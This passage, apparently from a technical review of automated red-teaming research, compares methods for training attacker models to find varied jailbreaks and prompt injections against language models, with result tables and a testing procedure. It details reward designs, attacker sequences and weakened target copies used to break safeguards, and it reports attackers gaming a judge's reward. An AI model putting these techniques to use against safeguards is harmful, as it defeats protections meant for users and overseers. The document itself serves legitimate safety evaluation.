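| Given goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 0.56 | 32% |
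| Also trained on sequences, overall difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 0.50 | 42% |
| Also trained on sequences, style difference | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 0.62 | 35% |

On jailbreaks, the style reward raised style variety from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. On injections, the gain in variety was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Attackers trained on sequences kept getting more varied over the ten test attempts, while the others did not, despite instructions in the messages to try something new. As in Tava's runs, measuring success within several attempts did not reveal this difference, because on jailbreaks the least varied attacker and the sequence-trained ones all reached 100% over ten attempts.

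The attackers also learned to ignore their goals. In the jailbreak task, the success score averaged the result of a goal-specific question with the moderation classifier's result, and the attackers mostly satisfied the classifier. On the goal-specific question alone, the attacker without sequence training succeeded 15% of the time and the sequence-trained attackers only 3%. A tester who credited each success to the assigned goal would badly overestimate coverage. In further experiments, with one run per setting, staying close to the example attack increased variety much more than the goal-specific question did.

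Rewards for difference can also make training less stable. When Padmakumar and colleagues added one to NVIDIA's attacker, some runs produced more varied attacks that worked more often on unfamiliar goals, but others collapsed and ended with very poor attackers.

In OpenAI's design, the record of earlier attacks covers only one sequence and starts empty for the next goal, so nothing in the reward stops the attacker from going through the same few styles for every goal.

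### Differing from earlier attackers

Li and colleagues use the earlier attackers themselves as the record. Their target, Llama-3.1 8B, stayed frozen throughout. The attacker receives an answer *y* that it should elicit and writes a prompt *x*. Training aims to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\log p(y|x)]+\beta_1H(\pi)-\beta_2H(\pi,p).$$

The first term is the log-probability that the target *p* gives the wanted answer. The entropy H(π) = −E[log π(*x*|*y*)] grows as the attacker spreads its probability over more prompts. The cross-entropy H(π, *p*) = −E[log *p*(*x*)] is high when the prompts are unlikely as text, so subtracting it discourages gibberish.

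The first stage is supervised. The target answers a large set of ordinary prompts, and the attacker learns to work backwards from each answer to the prompt. In the second stage the attacker writes several prompts for the same answer, and a program pairs them off. In each pair, the preferred prompt *x*_w is the one that makes the wanted answer more probable, and the other is *x*_l. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then maximises

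$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_w|y)}{\pi_{ref}(x_w|y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_l|y)}{\pi_{ref}(x_l|y)}\Big)\Big],$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This makes the better prompt more probable relative to the worse one. The updated attacker writes new prompts and the process repeats.

DPO alone often narrowed the attacker to one strategy, asking the target to repeat the wanted text. The third stage therefore trains a series of attackers and changes the reward for each. In round *i* the reward is

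$$r_i(x,y)=\log p(y|x)-\lambda\log\pi_{i-1}(x|y),\qquad\lambda=\beta_1-\beta_2,$$

where π_{i−1} is the average of all the attackers so far. Each new attacker starts again from the supervised stage. The penalty is the Frank–Wolfe slope of the entropy term: the derivative of −π log π is −log π − 1, and the −1 is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

Suppose the existing attackers write one prompt with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.0001. With λ = 0.5, a setting Li and colleagues used, the reward for the rarer prompt is higher by 0.5 × log 1,000, or about 3.5. The next attacker would therefore get a higher reward from the rarer prompt even if it were 30 times less likely to produce the wanted answer.

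Li and colleagues tested the method on 4,096 passages that the target had generated from web text, 50 harmful requests, and 574 harmful strings that the target had to reproduce exactly. The attacker had 25 tries at each. For web text, the score is the log-probability of the wanted passage on the best try, and values closer to zero are better.

| Attacker | Web text: score | Web text: entropy | Harmful requests: success | Harmful requests: entropy | Harmful strings: success | Harmful strings: entropy |
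|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −0.84 | 0.90 | 42% | 0.33 | 2.6% | 0.35 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.62 | 0.40 | 98% | 0.30 | 98.8% | 0.11 |
| Round 2 | −1.07 | 2.58 | 88% | 0.29 | 95.3% | 0.48 |
| Round 3 | −0.89 | 1.66 | 80% | 0.39 | 97.6% | 0.64 |
| Round 4 | −0.60 | 1.09 | 86% | 0.55 | 98.1% | 1.70 |
| All four rounds | −0.53 | 1.43 | 98% | – | 97.7% | – |

The web-text results support pooling the attackers. The second attacker began with a table of facts, the third wrote a natural lead-in, and the pool's best attempts beat those of any one attacker alone. On harmful requests and strings, the first attacker already succeeded almost every time, so the success rate couldn't show whether the later attackers added anything.

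The penalty can miss paraphrases of an old strategy. It depends on the probability an earlier attacker assigns to an exact wording, and an attacker that has collapsed onto one wording assigns almost no probability to any other. Li and colleagues ran into this in the jailbreak experiments, where each round had 15 iterations of DPO and the best attacker sometimes had too little entropy to be useful in the penalty. They kept that attacker for the pool but based the penalty on its version after the second iteration, which tended to use a similar strategy with more varied wording.

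The first stage also affects what the later ones can find. For jailbreaks, the supervised data came from real conversations with chatbots, which may include jailbreaks written by people. First-round attacks also worked against GPT-4o on 16% to 28% of the harmful requests, depending on where in the conversation the attack appeared, and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 26%. When Li and colleagues used machine-written conversations as the supervised data instead, these rates fell to between 0% and 8%, while success against the Llama target stayed at 100%. Some of the attackers' success against GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have come from human jailbreaks in the data.

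### Patching the target between rounds

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, keep the attacker's objective the same but change the model it attacks. They train an attacker for 1,000 steps and save the prompts that the judge scores as harmful. They then instruct the target to refuse all the prompts saved so far, and fine-tune it for 200 steps to give these refusals without the instruction. Next, they reset the attacker to its starting weights, empty its store of recent attacks, and train it again against the fine-tuned target. A full run trains five attackers and fine-tunes the target four times. Finally, they train one more attacker to imitate the saved prompts from every round.

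The attackers use GFlowNet training, which is meant to make the probability of generating a prompt *x* proportional to π_ref(*x*)·exp(*r*(*x*)/β), where *r*(*x*) is the average harm score of the answers. With β = 0.1, a patch that lowers a prompt's score from 1 to 0.1 lowers its weight by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,000. In principle, this comes close to rewarding only the failures that the pool would have missed, without anyone having to sort failures into modes.

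The attacker had 1.5 billion parameters, and the four targets had between 1.5 and 7 billion. The judge was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. In the evaluation, attacks were at most 20 tokens long and answers at most 30, so the judge classified only the opening of each answer. The main baseline was a single GFlowNet attacker trained for 5,000 steps without patches or restarts. Its training used as many target and judge queries as the five shorter runs combined, so this is the most direct published comparison between a sequence of attackers and one longer run.

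To compare the two methods, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned each target on 1,024 prompts from one and attacked it with the other. They also ran both final attackers on the original targets. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Target | Five attackers, on original | One long run, on original | Five attackers, on target patched against the long run | Long run, on target patched against the five |
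|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.4% | 90.7% | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.6% | 98.6% | 23.8% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.0% | 98.3% | 26.2% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 98.6% | 31.3% | 0.26% |

The long run had the higher success rate on every original target. But after a target had learned to refuse the long run's attacks, between a quarter and a third of the five-attacker sequence's attacks still worked. Almost none of the long run's attacks worked on a target that had learned to refuse the sequence's. The paper's headline gain of more than 400 times is 31.28% divided by 0.07%. That ratio is a poor measure of the size of the advantage because the 0.07% rests on a handful of successes. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across three runs.

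These extra attacks matter for a frozen target only if they also work on the original model, and the published rates show that some do. On Mistral, only 2% of the five-attacker attacks failed on the original and 31.3% worked on the patched model, so at least 29% worked on both. The same calculation gives minimums of about 20% for Gemma and 9% for Llama and Qwen. A patch based on everything typical of the long run did not fix these failures of the original.

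Yun and colleagues don't separate the effect of the patches from that of the restarts. Tava's experiments give some reason to think that restarts matter. The target there also learned to refuse successful attacks, but the attacker was never reset, and its range of attacks still narrowed. The two set-ups differ in many other ways, so only an experiment with restarts and no patches would settle whether restarts matter.

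### Replaying attacks on the original

*Active Attacks* changes the target model with each patch. This suits a developer who wants to harden the model, but someone testing a frozen model has to patch a copy and replay every successful attack on the original.

Patches can create weaknesses. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measured how defences against one kind of risk change others, using nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, covering 32 defended models, the defence significantly changed a risk it wasn't aimed at, usually for the worse. For four of the increases in risk, they also fine-tuned the model by a similar amount on harmless data. The increases did not appear, so retraining alone didn't explain them. Some side effects showed up only under stronger probing than direct questions. A trained attacker probes strongly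 too, so it may well find faults the patch introduced before it finds those of the original model.

Attacks also don't automatically carry over between closely related models. *One Leak Away* (2025) took five versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned for a different task, and tested attacks made for one on the others. Transfer was consistent but only moderate. Those versions differ from one another more than a lightly patched copy should differ from its original, but the result doesn't justify skipping the replay.

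The results in *Active Attacks* come close to a replay. The final attacker, which imitates prompts from all five rounds, succeeded on the original Qwen model 77.4% of the time. If each round supplied a fifth of its attacks and all the first-round attacks worked, about 72% of the later ones also worked. If the first round supplied half, the figure is about 55%. Yun and colleagues don't break the results down by round, so the real proportion is unknown, but the patches probably didn't create most of the faults that the later attackers found.

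A replay needs several tries per attack because the target's answers vary. An attack that works 30% of the time on the original target will fail a single try 70% of the time, but it will fail ten tries in a row less than 3% of the time. More tries also give the judge more chances to err. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one out of ten harmless answers about 18% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by requiring more than one success or by reading the answers.

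Replaying can't recover failures on subjects that the patched copy has learned to refuse altogether. Yun and colleagues checked that their patched Qwen model kept its scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but none of them tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. Meng and colleagues do measure this, and a tester could run a similar test on each copy.

### New failure modes or new wording

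The three designs define difference in different ways, and each definition leaves a loophole.

| | Beutel and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | The attacker's weights and its earlier attempts at the same goal | All earlier attackers, to score new prompts | The patched target and all successful prompts |
| A new attack must be | Unlike the closest earlier attempt in style | Improbable for the earlier attackers | Able to break the patched target |
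| Possible loophole | Superficial changes of style | Paraphrases | Wordings that the patch doesn't cover, or faults it created |

In experiments on prompt injection, *PIPETTE* (2026) found that trained attackers could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. Their estimated coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training.

The harmful-string results of Li and colleagues look like a case of this. Entropy rose from 0.11 in the first round to 1.70 in the fourth, but the published examples, one per round, all tell the target to reproduce the string and differ only in wording. They are weak evidence about the other attacks, but they show that higher entropy need not mean a new strategy. The examples for harmful requests differ somewhat more, since the first two rounds use role-play and the last two ask for a short sample of the forbidden content. The clearest change of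 strategy was on ordinary web text, where the attacker had no safety training to overcome.

Beutel and colleagues found something similar with the baseline that penalised attacks resembling recent batches. It scored respectably on variety, but its attacks seemed fairly uniform to a human reader. The team's own sequence-trained attackers changed the text more between attempts, especially on injections.

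Yun and colleagues measured variety by subject. They sorted prompts into Llama Guard's 11 categories of harm, plus one for harmless prompts, and calculated the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. Most prompts from the long GFlowNet run were questions about finding people's addresses, even though they were fairly spread out when measured with an ordinary encoder. The five-attacker sequence found attacks in six of the 11 categories. Variety rose with each round and levelled off by the fifth.

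This is better evidence of new failures than a change in wording, but it has two weaknesses. Harmless prompts count as a category, so an attacker can raise its variety score by failing some of the time. The judge also counted some innocuous exchanges as successes, including a published example of an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, filed under specialised advice. As patches remove the clearer failures, judge errors could make up a growing share of what remains, and the pool would appear to be reaching new categories when it was only finding new faults in the judge. Almost all the published attacks are also short, plain requests, so the attackers may have found new subjects but didn't find many new techniques.

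*PIPETTE* instead rewards successful attacks that use strategies not yet in a dictionary of known ones. It adds successful attacks to a permanent record during training and filters out near-duplicates. A fixed dictionary would keep rewarding the first new strategy the attacker found, and one built only from recent attacks would let the attacker return to old strategies. The average of earlier attackers in Li and colleagues' method and the growing set of prompts in *Active Attacks* also preserve the whole history, while OpenAI's attacker has access only to the current sequence.

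### What a round costs and what longer training can do

Patching takes little time compared with training the attackers. For the smallest target in *Active Attacks*, attacker training took 22 hours and 34 minutes in total, and the patches added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.8%. That is about four and a half hours per attacker and 20 minutes per patch. A frozen-target test would also have to run the replays, but these need only a few answers per successful attack and no training.

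In Li and colleagues' method, each round is another full run of DPO, and scoring a prompt requires its probability under all the earlier attackers, so each round takes more compute as the pool of attackers grows. All their experiments fitted on one machine with eight GPUs. Smaller attackers may reduce the compute further. An attacker with 1 billion parameters elicited all the harmful strings and 84% of the harmful responses, while one with 8 billion elicited 99% of the strings and all the responses.

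In OpenAI's sequence method, the attacker writes five attacks for each training example instead of one, though the method adds no separate rounds. The sequence-trained attackers may therefore have trained on more attacks than the others, which makes it harder to attribute all their variety to the difference reward.

Li and colleagues found that training one attacker for longer didn't work well. DPO improved the attacker for several iterations, but its performance could then drop sharply as it began to write gibberish. Adding rounds was safer. In a nine-round test on web text, success fell in the second round, when the penalty first applied, and then recovered, but the pool improved little after about the fourth. Giving all attackers equal weight in the average worked slightly better overall than favouring recent ones.

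A pool of attackers can seem better than a single attacker just because it gets more tries. Li and colleagues also trained three rounds of attackers to make the target endorse common misconceptions, using 3,600 test cases. With 25 tries per case, the attackers succeeded on 83.7%, 84.9% and 84.4% of cases, and drawing 25 tries from the pool gave 85.2%. Combining all 75 tries gave 93%, but the first attacker might have achieved much of that gain with 75 tries of its own. If the attackers' failures had been independent, all three would have failed on fewer than 1% of cases. They all failed on 7%, so they mostly struggled with the same ones. The penalty may have been too weak to separate them, since λ was 0.1 here, compared with 0.5 or 2 in the web-text and jailbreak experiments. On a second task with λ at 0.1, eliciting signs of mental disorders described in a psychiatric manual, pooling made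 almost no difference at 25 tries.

The equal-budget result in *Active Attacks* is stronger evidence for training in rounds, but it depends on the quality of the single long run. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that with a more stable version of the same kind of training, one attacker produced 134 distinct attacks on a frozen target, up from 17. Part of the five-attacker sequence's advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

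The most useful missing comparison is with several attackers trained separately on the unmodified target, with no penalty or patch. Restarts alone can produce some variety, since Tava's three runs ended with noticeably different mixes of strategies. Nobody knows how much of the gain comes from training each attacker away from the last, because no one has compared separately and sequentially trained attackers using equal compute.

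### A procedure for a frozen target

These results suggest the following procedure. None of the studies in this section tested the parts marked as untested.

1. Train an attacker on the original target with a varied list of goals, and save every successful attack.
2. Read a sample of the successes, discard the judge's errors and sort the rest by both harm and technique.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the target to refuse all the attacks found so far. *Untested:* make each copy from the original instead of patching the previous copy again, and mix in harmless requests with normal answers.
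4. *Untested:* before attacking the copy, check that it still answers harmless requests on the same subjects as the attacks.
5. Return the attacker to its starting weights and train it on the copy.
6. *Untested round by round:* replay each success several times on the original, and count only the attacks that work there.
7. *Untested:* spend the same budget on a fresh attacker trained on the original, and compare how many new failure modes each approach finds.
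8. Repeat from step 2. Gains levelled off after four or five rounds in the experiments of Li and colleagues and Yun and colleagues. *Untested:* stop after two rounds in a row without a new failure mode on the original.

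## Experiments that seek variety within one attacker

Each attacker in a pool needs its own full training run. The main alternative is to get many kinds of attack from one attacker by rewarding it for novelty, changing its training objective or choosing its instructions more carefully.

### A bonus for novelty

Hong and colleagues tried the first of these in 2024, adding two terms to the usual objective:

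$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)\Big].$$

The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for improbable prompts and so makes its writing more random. The scores *B*_i compare a new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written so far in training. One score penalises shared runs of words, and the other penalises similar meaning by adding up the cosine similarities between the new prompt's encoding and those of all the earlier prompts. Because it is a sum, the second score discourages subjects that many earlier prompts cover far more than it discourages exact repeats. If a thousand earlier prompts have an average similarity of 0.3 to a new one, the penalty is 300, and it changes by less than 1 if one of the thousand is an exact copy.

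The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Its targets included another copy of GPT-2, which continued film reviews, and the instruction-following model Dolly-7B. On the reviews, training with the novelty bonus elicited toxic text about as often as plain reinforcement learning did, but with more varied prompts. On Dolly, the prompts were more varied and also elicited more toxic answers. But the measures of variety closely resembled the two bonuses, and GPT-2 has no safety training to overcome.

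A later test was much less favourable. Kwon and colleagues trained several 1.5-billion-parameter attackers against a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, drew 1,024 prompts from each and grouped the successful ones by how similar their encodings were. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for maximising reward, succeeded 91.7% of the time, but its successes formed only three groups. Adding a novelty bonus raised the number of groups to four but cut the success rate to 36.8%.

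The two papers may disagree partly because Hong and colleagues scored every prompt written during training, while Kwon and colleagues scored only the finished attacker. A novelty bonus rewards the attacker for changing its attacks, so the attacker can go through many kinds during training yet produce only a few at any given point. A tester who uses such a bonus should save the successful attacks from the whole run.

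### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker maximises reward by using only its best attack. GFlowNet training, as in *Active Attacks*, instead teaches the attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. If one prompt has a reward of 0.9 and another 0.3, the trained attacker should write the first three times as often as the second.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, were the first to train attackers this way. Their five targets ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward for a prompt is

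$$R(x)=\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p_{harm}(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot\pi_{ref}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where *p*_harm is the judge's probability that the answer is harmful, and the second factor keeps the prompt close to natural language. Training then minimises the *trajectory balance* loss,

$$\mathcal L(x)=\big(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2.$$

The loss is zero for every prompt exactly when π(*x*) = R(*x*)/Z. For the probabilities to add up to 1, Z must equal the total reward of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute that total, so the training program has to learn Z along with the attacker.

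If the estimate of Z is too low, the loss raises the probability of whatever the attacker has just written, which encourages repetition. The language factor can also outweigh the harm score. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with almost equal harm scores, whose language factors had logarithms of −83, −88 and −26. A perfectly trained attacker would write the third about 10²⁵ times as often as the first.

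The remedy was a second stage. The program saves every prompt that passes thresholds for both harm and fluency, resets the attacker to its starting weights and trains it to imitate the saved prompts, counting each one equally. This takes less than 5% of the training time.

Kwon and colleagues changed the loss itself in Stable-GFlowNet. It compares two prompts at a time:

$$\mathcal L(x_1,x_2)=\Big[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2.$$

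Z cancels out of the ratios, so the program no longer has to estimate it. Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same ideal solution as the old one. They also skip pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since a small difference may come from chance variation in the target's answers or the judge's scores. At their main setting, they use a pair only if one reward is at least 1.65 times the other. They also replace the language factor with a floor on fluency. A prompt gets no reward if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, and above the floor its fluency doesn't affect the reward.

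The table gives averages over three runs. For the last two columns, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the target to refuse one attacker's attacks, then tested every attacker on those copies.

| Attacker | Success on original | Groups of attacks | Success after patch against plain GFlowNet | Success after patch against Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
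| PPO with novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Plain GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 22.5% | 0.75% |

The gain does not seem to come from exploiting one judge. Kwon and colleagues trained with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. When a different classifier, ShieldGemma, judged the attacks, 93.6% still succeeded, and these spanned 107 groups.

The fluency floor raised the number of groups more than the new loss did. With the old language factor, the attacker found 14 groups using the plain loss and 20 using the pairwise loss. With the floor, it found 67 and 108, and skipping near-equal pairs raised the pairwise count to 121. Z can also be avoided without comparing pairs, since replacing it with the average or the median of each batch gave 106 and 110 groups. The advantage of pairs is that the program can skip the uninformative ones.

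Many of the 134 groups are also close together. The attacks covered seven of the judge's categories of harm, up from four for the plain GFlowNet, but most were about violent crime. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained on eight other models, also covered seven categories, although only 7.4% of its attacks worked.

Even with perfect training, sampling in proportion to reward wouldn't cover failure modes evenly, because a mode's share of the attacks depends on how many prompts trigger it. Suppose 10,000 prompts trigger one mode and ten trigger another, all with the same reward. The second mode gets about 0.1% of the attacks, so 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance of including it. The method also doesn't favor more serious failures unless the reward is higher for them.

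### Rewarding strategies missing from a dictionary

*PIPETTE* finds that attackers can earn a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. This finding rests on two prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that, when rewarded for injections with different words or encodings, the attacker could earn the reward by changing letter case, rewording, or putting irrelevant text in front of the same strategy. PISmith's bonus for randomness shrinks once enough attacks succeed, which reduces the pressure to keep exploring.

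The attacker in *PIPETTE*, called PIPETTE-Red, earns its novelty reward for strategies instead. After each success, a language model describes how the injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An encoder turns each description into a column of numbers in a matrix *X*. A program then looks for a dictionary *D* of 32 basic strategies that can approximately rebuild all the descriptions, using only a few entries for each:

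$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}.$$

The matrix Γ records how much of each entry goes into each description, and the second term pushes most of these amounts to zero. One attack can therefore count as a combination of known strategies.

For each new attack, the program picks the five most relevant dictionary entries, and a second language model grades how completely they explain the attack. This grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the *explainability score* (ES). The novelty reward is 1 − ES for a successful attack and zero for a failed one, so the attacker gains nothing from strange text that doesn't work. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps.

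This reward also gives GRPO something to learn from when every attempt in a group succeeds. PIPETTE-Red's training compares the novelty rewards within a group separately, so it can still favour the attempts that used an unfamiliar strategy.

The researchers used the same score to estimate coverage of attacks not used in training. They took these attacks from ChatInject, a published set of ready-made injections that imitate chat formatting. At intervals during each attacker's training, they built a dictionary from all its successes so far and measured how well the dictionary explained the ChatInject attacks. The score should keep rising if the attacker keeps finding strategies like those in ChatInject. The table shows the results for two frozen targets, along with the share of 560 training tasks on which each attacker succeeded at least once.

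| Attacker | Qwen3-4B: tasks broken | Qwen3-4B: ES on unseen attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: tasks broken | Llama-3.1-8B: ES on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | levelled off near 0.20 | 25.2% | levelled off near 0.35 |
| PISmith | 68.8% | flat or falling after step 50 | 27.3% | flat or falling after step 50 |
| PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | reached about 0.60 | 41.1% | reached about 0.77 |

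On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke nearly as many tasks as PIPETTE-Red, but its later successes added little that helped explain the unseen attacks. The scores are average grades, so 0.60 doesn't mean the dictionary covers 60% of possible strategies. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and the same grader supplied PIPETTE-Red's reward during training. ChatInject is also only one family of attacks. PIPETTE-Red also attempted three times as many tasks per step as the other two methods. It made six attempts at each of 12 tasks, while RL-Hammer made 32 and PISmith 16 at each of four.

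The researchers also checked variety without relying on the grader. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B to resist each attacker's successful attacks, then tested the copies against three attacks that none of them had met. The strongest of the three succeeded on 47.5% of 40 tasks against the copy trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% for RL-Hammer's smaller collection and 20.0% for PIPETTE-Red's. The gap between the last two is only three tasks, but PIPETTE-Red's collection also gave the lowest figure in the other three comparisons, which used a second target, a second training method, or both.

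### Choosing which known ingredients to combine

A tester can also vary the attacker's instructions without changing its weights. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. Each instruction combines one request with one tactic, which gives about 672 million possible instructions. Zymet and colleagues train a small neural network to choose the combinations, whereas an earlier method, WildTeaming, picks them at random.

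Choosing a combination is treated as a *bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only the payoff of the option chosen. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations. The network estimates each one's chance of success, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ², and the program draws a score from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The combination with the highest score becomes the attacker's instruction, and the program updates the network with the judge's verdict. An unfamiliar combination has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins even when its estimate is low. A single setting, λ, controls the width. The network needs only 2,201 weights because its inputs are encodings that place related texts close together. One success therefore also raises the estimates for similar combinations.

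Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of each method against three frozen models. The "subtle" setting favours exploration and the "aggressive" one favours what has worked before.

| Target | Method | Successes | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 0.271 |
| | Subtle | 3,626 | 3,021 | 0.270 |
| | Aggressive | 5,673 | 2,613 | 0.336 |
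| Llama-3-70B | Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| | Subtle | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| | Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 1,830 | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| | Subtle | 2,465 | 2,240 | 0.269 |
| | Aggressive | 5,579 | 1,900 | 0.353 |

Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting had nearly three times as many successes as the subtle one but covered fewer different requests, because it used each successful request about four times. The subtle setting had more successes and covered more requests than random choice, and its attacks were about as dissimilar as random ones. When each instruction contained three tactics instead of one, the aggressive setting's successes against Llama-3.3-70B fell to 3,711, but the number of different requests rose to 2,725.

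The network's training carried over to other targets. After training on Mistral-7B, the subtle version succeeded in 18.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 15.5% for the version trained on Llama-3-70B. The aggressive version did worse when transferred, succeeding in 25.4% of trials instead of 45.0%.

On HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, the method succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The reported figures for the best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, were 97.6% and 67.2%. The method had up to 150 attempts at each request, so its results show how many requests it can eventually succeed on, but give little indication of how reliably it does so.

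The method can search documented tactics systematically, but its main limit is that the network can't generate a tactic missing from its collection. Zymet and colleagues note that AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own tactics, may find new ones.

### Exploring when success is rare

A reward for new strategies does little if almost no attacks succeed. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the attacker into two models. One writes a general strategy, and the other applies it to each harmful request. Reinforcement learning changes only the first model, so each success is evidence about a whole strategy instead of a single prompt.

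Before querying the target, the program checks that the strategy differs from earlier ones and that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. Liu and colleagues call this dynamic strategy pruning in the version they published at ICLR in 2026.

The second part makes the reward less sparse. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target on harmful answers to weaken its safety training. An attack earns 0 if even the weakened copy answers safely, 1 if only the copy fails and 2 if the original fails too. The attacker can therefore start learning before it has broken the real target. Yin and colleagues used models that were easier to attack for a similar purpose, but Liu and colleagues use a weakened copy of the target itself.

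The copy must be weak enough to fail fairly often but still resemble the original. Liu and colleagues weaken the target in steps by fine-tuning it and look for reversals, where one copy fails on a prompt that a more heavily weakened copy handles safely. A sudden rise in reversals suggests that the fine-tuning has started to scramble the model's behaviour, so they use the last copy before the rise.

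The Auto-RT paper tested 16 open models and measured the average success rate of each method's 100 best strategies on requests not used in training. For Gemma 2 2B, plain reinforcement learning reached 6.2% and Auto-RT 48.2%. Early stopping alone reached 7.4% and the weakened copy alone 25.3%, so the two parts worked much better together. The weakened copy alone also made the strategies slightly more alike than plain reinforcement learning did, while the combination made them more varied. An easier reward can evidently make an attacker's strategies narrow faster unless something else counteracts this.

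Auto-RT's gains were uneven. On Llama 3 8B, it reached 15.0% against 14.6% for plain reinforcement learning, and on Gemma 2 9B the two were level. On R2D2, a model hardened against automated attacks, showing an untrained attacker four examples worked better than Auto-RT, at 27.2% against 12.5%.

Testers without access to the target's weights can't fine-tune a copy, but they can weaken the target by putting examples in its prompt. When Liu and colleagues did this with two larger models, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 14.9% on Llama 3 70B and from 4.5% to 14.5% on Qwen 2.5 72B.

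### One attacker or a pool

None of these studies compared a single varied attacker with a pool of attackers given the same budget. Kwon and colleagues cite *Active Attacks* but did not run its sequence of five attackers. Each paper's method beat a plain GFlowNet attacker by a wide margin, so either could be the better choice.

The results show that one varied attacker can replace a pool built by repeating plain training. In Kwon and colleagues' test, a PPO attacker found three groups of attacks, while a Stable-GFlowNet attacker found 134. If every further PPO attacker found three entirely new groups, it would take 45 of them to match the one Stable-GFlowNet attacker. Under the same assumption, it would take eight plain GFlowNet attackers. A Stable-GFlowNet training step takes about as long as a plain GFlowNet step, so improving the training method is a better first step than training more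 copies of a narrow attacker.

One attacker may also be enough to survey documented attacks. The subtle bandit covered more requests than random choice in the same number of trials, and a run took only 10 to 12 hours. A second run at the aggressive setting might add requests that the first missed, but Zymet and colleagues don't report how much the two overlap.

A single attacker gives weaker evidence that few failures remain. After the patch against Stable-GFlowNet, only 0.75% of that attacker's new attacks worked, but Kwon and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the patched copy, so other failures may remain. Liu and colleagues attacked each model a second time after defending it against the first round's strategies. On Gemma 2 2B, Auto-RT's success rate barely moved, from 48.2% to 47.9%, so either the first round had not exhausted the ways to break the model or the defence had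 blocked little beyond particular wordings. On R2D2 it rose from 12.5% to 41.8%, which suggests that the defence created new weaknesses. A tester of a frozen target would have to replay the second round's attacks on the original model to tell these explanations apart.

Adding more attackers doesn't help if they all miss the same categories of harm. Kwon and colleagues compared the categories reached by five very different methods, and the judge classed none of their successes as a sexual crime. The researchers suspect that the judge labelled such attacks as violent crime. If so, the gap comes from the judge's labels, and a pool of all five attackers would have the same gap.

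## Experiments in which the target learns as well

Some researchers train the target, which they usually call a *defender*, along with the attacker because they want a safer model as well as a list of failures. Their results can show what testers lose by freezing the target, but it's easy to mix up three possible benefits. Training the two together might help the attacker break more models, make its attacks more varied, or make the defender safer. A safer defender doesn't help anyone testing the original model.

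### A game between two pools

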